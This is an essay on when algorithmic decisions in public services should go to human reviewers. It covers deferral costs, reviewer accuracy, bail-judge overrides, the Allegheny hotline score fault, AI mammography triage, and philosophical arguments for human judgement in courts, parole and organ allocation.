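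Errors are rarely all equally harmful. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested deferral on predictions of whether the Columbia River would be warm enough to harm salmon. They weighted a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to review if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance is above 33%. A benefits office that thinks wrongly stopping someone's income is far worse than overpaying for a month should likewise send refusals to a person at a much lower chance of error than approvals. Kentucky's automatic release scheme is an extreme case, because a judge sees everyone the rule does not release.

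The formula must use the person's error rate on the cases that person will receive. Cases that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too. If the person gets 12% of such cases wrong, a review costs 15 on average, and the tool should keep the case it was 90% sure of. Yu, Liu and Zhang show that reviewing a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the tool on that group. In one of their tests, the reviewer needed to be about 93% accurate to be worth consulting.

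Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) points out that most deferral methods treat a person's reliability as fixed. Its method uses the reviewer's recent results to predict how reliable they will be on the next case. If a reviewer's error rate rises from 5% to 8% by late afternoon, the average loss per review is 11, and the tool should now decide a case that would have gone to the reviewer in the morning. An agency could also shorten reviewers' shifts.

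### Where the tool's confidence fails

The formula depends on the tool's estimate of its own chance of error, which is least reliable in the cases that most need a person. In a broken-leg case, such as Meehl's cinema-goer, a tool can assign a 97% probability to a wrong answer, and under the costs above, the formula would leave the decision to the tool.

Unfamiliar cases cause similar trouble. Yu, Liu and Zhang warn that a model's estimate of its own errors can be falsely low on a river it was not trained on. They added a check that measures how far each new case is from the training data and flags distant ones as doubtful. When they moved the tool to ten other measuring stations, the check flagged every case. It had correctly detected unfamiliar conditions but could not identify which predictions were wrong, so people would have had to review everything. Reviewing everything scored best at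 eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time.

More elaborate estimates of doubt may not help much. On the original river, a model combining six kinds of warning sign ranked predictions by their chance of being wrong slightly better than the tool's plain confidence score did. But it led to higher costs, 0.567 a day against 0.416, because it sent too many safe days for review.

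Medical software has the same weakness. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care. The software had done well on older mammograms from British screening services, but the new cases differed enough that the team had to reset the software's threshold.

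A check for unfamiliar cases may miss a defendant who is in hospital with a broken leg, because their court record can be ordinary. Someone has to supply the missing fact. An agency therefore needs ways for a case to reach a person even when the tool reports high confidence. Staff who meet the applicant can refer the case to a reviewer, the applicant can ask for a review, and the agency can check a random sample of the cases the tool decided.

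### Testing whether experts know something the data lack

Before paying for reviews, an agency can check whether its experts have useful information that the tool lacks. Experts can have such information and still make worse decisions than the tool overall, so comparing their accuracy with the tool's is not enough.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test and tried it on doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

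The researchers counted an admission as justified if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or had to be readmitted in that time.

| Who gets admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Share admitted among those who needed it | Share sent home among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 99% | 24% |
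| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

A cut-off at 1 or 2 would have spared many patients a needless admission while missing very few who needed one. A hospital that looked only at these figures might use the score alone to decide whom to admit.

The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts and swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors know nothing beyond those facts, a swap should be as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and only 2 better. A result this lopsided would almost never happen by chance, so the doctors were apparently using information that no formula built on the nine facts could include.

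The other 956 pairs were uninformative, mostly because the doctors admitted nearly everybody. The outcome measure may also be flawed, because a patient already in hospital may be more likely to get urgent treatment, which would make the admission look wise. Alur, Laine and colleagues think this is a minor problem, because a different specialist usually decides on that treatment and the study counted discharged patients who came back. The method also needs closely matched patients, so it will not work for a tool that reads entire medical files, where no two patients are alike.

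In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for cases in which an expert's opinion adds something. They group cases that a set of algorithms cannot tell apart, then check whether experts can. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing eight algorithms from a public competition with three radiologists at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms answered "collapsed" for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, and the radiologists' opinions contained information about which of those patients were healthy.

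The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but also cleared 17 who were ill. Letting that radiologist decide would have produced 41 errors instead of 42. The radiologist's opinion is more useful as extra information. It changes the best estimate of the chance of a collapsed lung from 72% for every patient in the group to 79% for those the radiologist called ill and 49% for those the radiologist called healthy. A hospital could order a further scan for the patients called healthy.

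Deferral by confidence could easily have missed these patients, because a rule that accepts the software's answer whenever eight algorithms agree would never have sent their X-rays to a radiologist. The evidence is limited, though, because the "correct" answers were the majority votes of five other radiologists, who may share habits with the three in the test. The three also saw only the X-ray, so a better algorithm might learn to detect what they saw. Better image analysis would still not reveal blood thinners that are missing from the record.

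### When judges override the algorithm

An expert can also have extra information and misuse it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw a risk score with a recommendation, and they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

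The researchers wanted to separate skill from leniency. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. They compared the shares of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. To deal with selective labels, they estimated the missing outcomes from the results of judges who released almost everyone. They could do this because cases reached the judges more or less at random.

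About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better, though the true share who did better could be close to zero or about a fifth. Overall, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that estimate has a wide margin of error.

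The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court cannot identify good reviewers by counting overrides. They also had similar experience and politics, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges were also harsher on people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

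These judges had little chance to learn anything unusual about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and usually asked no questions. The result is strong evidence against letting judges override a score after a quick look at the same paperwork. It is weaker evidence about a judge who hears from both lawyers, and the Dane County judge sorted defendants better than the local formula did.

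Studies of other professions have had mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. Overrides can also introduce bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges' departures from the state's sentencing tool were associated with longer sentences for Black people.

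Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise, even with more than three years of data, to support a rule that lets only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm. A court could more reasonably require judges to record the fact behind each override, and then check which kinds of fact matter.

### When the score itself was wrong

The child-protection hotline that Lee and colleagues mention is a more encouraging example. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the family's risk. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

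*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) draws on a fault in which some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a score based on incorrect facts. The researchers later recalculated what those scores should have been.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They were mostly right to do so, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that band. Staff investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory mark at nearly the same rate however low the displayed score was.

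Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory mark and 57% of those marked by mistake. This may be partly because dropping a marked case required a supervisor's approval, while investigating it did not. A rule that makes high scores harder to override than low ones will leave more scores that are too high uncorrected, and an unnecessary investigation is a serious intrusion on a family.

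Staff probably did not notice the fault itself and may have relied on what the caller said. They had not ignored the tool altogether, though, because the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well because they could still hear the call and look up the correct facts in the family's records, and because they had learned the job before the score existed. Somebody hired since then might not do as well. The study does not establish which of these conditions mattered most, because it looked back at existing records and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

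### A division of work that a trial tested

Few agencies have tested on a large scale a way of dividing cases between people and software. The best example is Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial of almost 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned half to this standard procedure and half to one in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

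*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's full results. Some figures come from news summaries and an earlier analysis.

| | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
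| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main purpose was to check that the new procedure did not lead to more cancers between screenings, and the procedure passed. The 12% reduction in these cancers could be due to chance. In the interim results, the procedure reduced the reading work by 44%. This is about what we would expect, because *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that around 90% of the images went to a single reader. At that rate, a hundred women need about 110 readings instead of 200.

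This is a cautious form of deferral, because the software never cleared a woman by itself. Its score only determined whether one radiologist or two would read her images. If it gave a low score to an image that showed cancer, a radiologist could still notice, though the low score might have made them less careful. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the extra cancers found may never have harmed the woman.

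In another Swedish study, two radiologists read each image without seeing the software's result, and if the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both had judged it clear. This protects the radiologists' independence but saves none of their reading time. A clinic with enough radiologists might prefer it, while one with a shortage would have good reason to choose the sorting method.

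### Green's argument against oversight rules

Researchers in a hospital trial count what the radiologists miss, but governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm without checking what that person misses. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 oversight policies. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that staff be able to override the tool, and some say the human involvement must be "meaningful".

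Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In experiments, people follow bad advice, reject good advice and add their own biases. Yet having a person in the process reassures lawmakers and the public, so an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to justify. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the result. If Green is right, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none, because it removes the pressure to ask whether the agency should use the tool at all.

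From 2014, a computer in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks were supposed to correct its results where necessary, but they changed fewer than one in 100, according to the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch errors, as the Allegheny staff and the emergency doctors did. These cases are evidence against any general claim that oversight fails, but an agency can't rely on them unless it has checked whether its own staff resemble those in Allegheny or those in the Polish job centres.

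Green's alternative is for agencies to show that a tool suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the tool. But the Allegheny fault arose in the running system, and advance approval could not have corrected a particular family's score. An agency therefore needs both advance approval and checks on individual cases while the tool is in use. Testing also takes time, during which people go on making the decision unaided, with whatever errors they make now.

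Some defenders of oversight would add that a person in the process does more than correct errors, such as by listening to the applicant. Green's argument does not refute that, but an agency that keeps staff for this reason should say so and not count them as a safeguard against mistakes. Green's strongest point is that the burden of proof belongs on the agency. An agency that justifies using an imperfect tool by citing human review should be able to say what share of the tool's errors its reviewers catch.

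### What a reviewer needs

Arithmetic can often show that a review is not real. If an official has to approve 400 cases in a six-hour day, each case gets 54 seconds, including the time to open the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 payment requests they refused with the help of a computer system. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete.

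If a proper check takes ten minutes, the official can do 36 in a six-hour day, or 9% of the 400 cases. The agency can hire about ten more people or choose which 36 cases to review. If it chooses, Yu, Liu and Zhang show that it should take the cases where a review is expected to save the most after subtracting its cost. Asking one person to glance at all 400 is probably the worst use of the six hours, because they would sign off every case but properly check very few.

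Reviewers also need facts that did not come from the tool, as the Allegheny staff had. In a benefits office, these would be the claimant's documents and telephone number.

Reviewers must have the authority to change the result, and using it should not be harder or riskier for them than agreeing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the reluctance to depart from a recommendation that Albright's Kentucky results suggest. If an official must write a page to disagree but only click once to agree, or is held personally responsible only for overrides that go wrong, the agency is encouraging agreement. Requiring a short reason for both choices would be fairer, and so would judging reviewers on a random sample of all their decisions.

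People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searched pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A good tool rarely makes errors, so the people reviewing its decisions face the same difficulty.

Agencies can measure how often reviewers catch the tool's errors by planting test cases with known errors among the real ones. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Suppose an agency plants 40 wrong recommendations over a month and a reviewer catches 24 of them, or 60%. If the tool makes eight real errors a day, about three a day are probably getting through. With only 40 test cases, the reviewer's true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, but even a rough figure helps the agency tell whether a reviewer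 who never disagrees with the tool has an excellent tool or is not reading the files.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including missing facts as well as obvious contradictions. Staff must also remove the errors before they affect anybody, and afterwards tell reviewers which ones they missed, so that reviewers can learn from the tests as well as be assessed by them.

### When to loosen the checks

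Full review is expensive, so agencies usually want to reduce it once a tool has done well for a while. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then reviews only a weekly sample.

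The *rule of three* estimates how high the true error rate could still be when a review finds no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if the physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be near 3%, which would mean about 300 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. If they find none in all 500, the estimated upper limit falls to 0.6%.

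That calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only half of them, a clean record for 100 patients is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%, which is another reason to plant test cases. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first 100, who may be younger or healthier than those who sign up once the service is well known. The weekly sample can detect such a change only slowly. At 20 patients a week, it would take 15 weeks without an error to show that the rate was probably below 1%.

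This may be good enough for acne. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to reverse. A hundred cases would be far too few for a drug that kills one patient in 200 if the prescriber overlooks an interaction. A system that always overlooked the interaction would still have about a 60% chance of treating all hundred patients without a death.

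## Asking whether a person should decide even when the tool is more accurate

If Utah's physicians checked 10,000 of the software's acne prescriptions and found nothing wrong, few patients would see much need for a doctor to approve each one. But if a tool had an equally good record in criminal cases, many people would still want a judge to pass sentence. We can test their reasons by imagining a perfect predictor, a tool that always forecasts correctly what would follow from each possible decision. Some arguments for a human decision-maker would fail against such a tool, while others would be as strong as they are now.

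### Arguments that weaken as tools improve

The most common arguments are about competence. People complain that a tool lacks common sense, misses the context or cannot tell that a witness is frightened. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued that only testing could settle such claims. A record of right and wrong answers is enough for a decision with a clear standard, such as which horse will win a race. If the standard is fuzzy, as in grading an essay, the testers must also examine the reasons the computer gives.

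At the time, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was arguing that computers would make little further progress because they could not grasp a whole situation immediately, as people do. Moor agreed that they lacked this ability, and gave the example of a pun about Christopher Columbus having "global recognition", which any reader would get but no computer of the day could. But he refused to predict that computers would never manage it, and current language models explain the pun easily.

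In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson find it plausible for now that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss. They expect this claim to become less convincing too, so they looked for an argument that better technology could not undermine.

### Whether judging requires a human life

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had been looking for one since the 1960s. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. When John McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not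 give such work to computers even if computers could do it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Judging or treating people well requires an understanding of things like love, shame and the fear of death.
2. People gain that understanding by living a human life, which no computer does.
3. So even a computer that reaches the right decision reaches it on a basis that nobody should accept.

Moor answered the first two steps by arguing that outsiders can be competent. A foreign doctor may treat a remote community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer may be good at treating infections even though it never gets one.

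Only the third step would still be an objection to a perfect predictor, and Moor asked what "basis" means in it. It might mean the computer's inner workings, but we also know little about a colleague's inner workings, and we rely on the colleague's record and reasons instead. If it means the reasons given, a computer might one day give excellent ones, such as detailed precedents or a new theory of justice.

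Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, defends a version of the third step that avoids this reply. Even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would rule, its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the reasons that make a ruling valid. Similarly, a betting market that always correctly predicted the Supreme Court's judgments would not be deciding cases.

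This may not describe current models, since developers now train them to reason through problems and not just to continue texts. The argument also assumes that human judges rule for good legal reasons. The argument is strongest for an appeal court, whose reasons become law for later cases, and much weaker for a magistrate who sets bail in minutes and whose decisions a short decision tree can mostly reproduce.

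### Who chooses the goals

Moor drew his own line somewhere else. He considered three rules for limiting computers and found a counterexample to each.

| Proposed rule | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Computers should not make decisions that people want to make | A computer's diagnoses might save many more lives |
| Computers should not make decisions that people make better | The work might be so dangerous or boring that sparing people is worth some extra mistakes |
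| Computers should not make decisions that people cannot override | Computers might drive safely, with accidents soaring whenever passengers took over |

Moor kept one restriction, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which come first. We judge every other decision by how well it serves these goals, so we would have no standard for judging a computer's choice of goals. He thought this restriction would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

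Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that the restriction is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. For example, using predicted cost to rank patients amounted to a choice between saving money and treating illness, even though nobody had asked the software to make that choice.

Johnson's objection leaves Moor's restriction just as important but makes it harder to follow, because people have to look for value choices inside technical settings such as labels and thresholds. Even a perfect predictor would need those settings. However, a legislature or a hospital board can choose a threshold once for a million cases. Moor's argument is a good reason for people to write the rule, but not for a person to apply it each time.

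### The claim to be judged as an individual

A defendant may accept that 30% of people with her record miss court and still object to being jailed for what other people did. Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms conflict with the law's commitment to individual justice. The law's credibility has traditionally come from careful evaluation of the particular person, whereas an algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population.

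The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the fullest reply in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), where he finds a problem with each premise.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The state should judge people only on their own conduct and merits | Seat-belt and vaccination laws rightly apply to everyone, including careful drivers and healthy children |
| A statistical tool treats people only as members of a group | Designers can let a tool use all the relevant facts that are reasonably available |
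| A human decision-maker treats people as individuals | Even good human judgement often relies on generalisations |

Huq concedes more when a court has to decide what somebody did. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. One person sees that the screen is blue, and another knows only the statistic. Both believe the screen is blue, but only the first would have noticed if it were not.

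This matters because punishment is supposed to deter. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed the fence without paying, and a court fined all 1,000 because each was 90% likely to be guilty. The court would be right about 90% of them, but nobody would have a reason to buy a ticket next time. Better calibration would not help, because the fine would not depend on whether a particular person had paid.

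But the objection also applies to a human judge who relies on the 90% figure, and it does not apply to a program that checks ticket records. It restricts the evidence a court may use to blame someone, whoever or whatever decides.

Huq sees no obvious objection to using group statistics for predictions, such as those in bail and parole. But there seems to be one when the result is jail, which harms a defendant as much as punishment does. If the score depends mainly on her age and her old convictions, nothing she does this year can improve it much. This is a reason to use more cues that people can change, but again it doesn't show that a person must make the prediction.

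### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on democratic equality. They call it *role-reversibility*.

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A juror could one day be the defendant, but a machine could not.
3. So a machine's verdict is not an act of self-government, however accurate it is.

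Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that people who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. They regard the criminal jury as the clearest example, because a juror could also be put on trial and may look at the defendant and think, "That could have been me." They say the law will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. Their argument would hold even if a tool predicted perfectly.

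Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions the first premise. He accepts that it holds for human judges, but only because it serves other ends, which AI judges might serve in another way. For example, if one end is to stop judges from imposing harsh penalties they would never face, lawmakers who are subject to the criminal law could set the AI judge's penalties. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that those lawmakers would never have to face a particular defendant and imagine being in that person's place.

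The second premise is also less true of real courts than it sounds. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, and a judge on a good salary is unlikely to spend 83 days in jail because they can't afford bail. The argument therefore supports juries well, but it is much weaker for specialist officials who will probably never need the benefits or visas they decide on.

### Mercy and changing the rule

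A court shows mercy when it imposes a lighter penalty than someone deserves. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes mercy as softening the harshness of a general rule in a particular case. Mercy requires attention to the whole story of a person's life, including past and present hardship. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a later lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice.

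The stronger claim seems to need two premises. One is that no rule can specify when to show mercy, because a rule would make mercy something the person was owed. The other is that a computer can only follow rules. The second premise is doubtful now that a language model can read a prisoner's life story and recommend a lighter sentence without a list of permitted grounds.

A better argument concerns authority. Only a creditor can forgive a debt, even if a calculator could identify exactly which debts a kind creditor would forgive. Similarly, only someone with the power to punish on the public's behalf can give up that power in a particular case. This would be true even if the software predicted perfectly. So a person must decide whether to grant mercy, though software could still search the files for prisoners whose cases deserve a second look.

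The main objection to mercy is that people grant it unequally. ProPublica reported in 2011 that white applicants for American presidential pardons were nearly four times as likely to succeed as minority applicants. A state that allows mercy therefore needs to record who receives it.

A hard case can also be a reason to change the rule for everyone. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case. A tool's accuracy measures only how well it matches the existing rule or the recorded outcomes, so a tool could apply a bad rule with perfect accuracy. Huq accepts that human decisions can help the law develop from case to case, and that a democracy may want to leave some of a law's aims open. But he points out that a legal system can place the power to revise the law outside individual decisions. Someone with authority to change the rule needs to see the hard cases regularly, but does not have to decide all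 the ordinary ones.

### Decisions that only optimise a prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object, as a class, to tools that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision on the prediction. For the 2024 version, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and closely examined eight important tools, including COMPAS. Most of their seven criticisms would not apply to a perfectly accurate tool.

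| Criticism | Would it apply to a perfect predictor? |
|---|---|
| The people scored differ from those in the training data | No |
| Many social outcomes are too hard to predict | No |
| The tool is less accurate for some groups | No |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | No, because it would foresee this |
| A prediction does not show which action would help | No, because it forecasts the result of each action |
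| The outcome measured is not the one that matters | Yes |
| Giving people a way to contest decisions uses up the savings | Yes |

We should expect this, because Wang and colleagues mainly aim to show that these tools don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. The fifth criticism is particularly important for real tools. A correct forecast that a defendant will miss court does not show whether to jail him or pay his bus fare.

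Wang and colleagues conclude that such a tool is illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. But judges and parole boards also make predictions, often bad ones, and nobody asks them to justify their methods first. A stricter standard for software can protect a worse human system just because it was there earlier. Narayanan (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, partly addresses this problem in a later essay, *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, which argues for assessing decision systems in the organisations and political settings that use them. Under that approach, a county would have to compare its whole bail process with and without the tool.

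### The cost of refusing the better tool

At a fair in Los Angeles, Dawes overheard a young woman complaining that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview, and so couldn't tell what she was like. Dawes agreed that they couldn't, but thought they wouldn't have learned it from an interview either. An applicant's grades represent three and a half years of work. He thought it conceited, and therefore unethical, for a committee to believe without evidence that ten minutes with her file or half an hour of conversation would be fairer. He argued that if adding up a few numbers gives the best decisions, deciding any other way is "cheating the people we serve".

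This is a serious challenge to every argument above, because human decisions can harm people. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' overrides led to about 240 more missed hearings or new arrests for every 10,000 people released. Anyone who wants those judges to keep their discretion for the sake of dignity or equality has to explain why those values justify the additional missed hearings and arrests. Huq gives an example from outside the courts, in which Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes. The human choices that replaced it had a far lower success rate.

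Dawes also found that people's objections could change when they had to defend an unpopular decision. In 1970 he suggested a points system for dividing cuts in fellowships among departments at the University of Oregon. Colleagues told him nobody could systematise human judgement. Six months later they adopted such a system, because they realised they could not justify cuts made by intuition.

Inconsistency between judges makes Dawes's case stronger. In a 1981 study by Kevin Clancy and colleagues, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 imaginary cases and agreed unanimously on prison in only three. Decisions in real cases can be even less consistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, reports that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Differences between the applicants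 are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The role-reversal argument is weak when a refugee's future depends mostly on which judge gets the file.

A single tool would end this inconsistency, but it would also make the same mistakes about everyone. Sentencing guidelines and panels of judges can also reduce inconsistency. Dawes's argument applies only where the tool is better, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of comparisons between judges and algorithms as mixed. They cite a review in which six American bail tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the measure used to test Epic's sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

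Huq goes further than Dawes by asking whether anyone has a right to a human decision. He doubts that a person's involvement protects dignity. In a crowded welfare office or court, a powerful stranger may air your failings in public, judge you in a few minutes and dislike you. A machine might be less humiliating. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, one that is based on sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality.

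Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond to this kind of argument in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that human failings do not automatically make a machine the better choice, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, since he thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, at least until it is possible "to settle morals by machine". He objects to a general right covering every automated decision, so he and Moor disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest.

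### What people prefer

In most experiments, people prefer human involvement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked people to rate the fairness of imaginary government decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Ratings were highest when an official decided with help from a machine's prediction, and lowest when the machine decided alone. Different beliefs about accuracy explained part of the gap.

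In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. Participants rated an AI judge that did both about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The gap seemed to come more from a belief that human judges are more accurate and thorough than from doubt that an AI judge could understand a person's point of view. That belief may change as people get used to better tools.

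Across nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the result was good. Participants thought that machines could not fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the dislike but did not remove it.

Nearly all these participants were imagining a case, and someone who has waited two years for a hearing may answer differently. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, makes this point in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He notes that customers who use eBay's fully automated dispute system are more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision. But losing a refund is much less serious than losing one's liberty, so the example is more relevant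 to small claims than to prison. Surveys can help an agency predict whether people will accept a system, but they cannot show that it treats a minority fairly.

### A parole decision

Suppose a parole board is considering a prisoner who has served his minimum term. A very accurate tool estimates his chance of committing a violent crime at 8% under ordinary supervision, and at 3% if he gets a hostel place and drug treatment. The board has no good reason to replace these figures with its own impression, given how badly the Pennsylvania interviewers did. But somebody still has to decide whether 3% is low enough and whether the state should pay for the hostel. Lawmakers could settle both questions in advance for most prisoners, which is consistent with Moor's argument.

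Two reasons remain for having a person decide. One is mercy, which matters if the prisoner is dying or has a child who needs him. The other is that his case may show a fault in the rules. Both usually favour release. A state could therefore automatically release everyone the tool rates below an agreed level of risk, much as Kentucky does before trial, and require a person to decide whether to keep anyone else in prison. That person should accept the tool's estimate unless they can name a relevant fact that it left out. The same arrangement would suit other predictions that can lead to people losing their liberty or their children.

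The arguments for having a person decide are stronger when the decision is a finding of guilt. It matters that jurors are the defendant's equals, and the court is blaming someone for a past act rather than estimating a risk.

### A scarce organ

When two patients need the same liver, giving it to one out of mercy can mean that the other dies. Their doctors are poorly placed to choose between them, because each wants to save their own patient. Since 2002, American hospitals have mainly ranked adults waiting for a liver by a score calculated from blood tests, which predicts who will die soonest without a transplant. The earlier system relied more on waiting time and doctors' assessments of symptoms.

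The most important human decision is what the score should measure. In 2018, Britain introduced a score that compares how long patients are likely to live with and without a liver transplant, but counts only the next five years. A 25-year-old who might gain 40 years gets no credit for the other 35. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia et al., 2024) found that the system put younger patients at a disadvantage. More accurate five-year predictions would not correct this.

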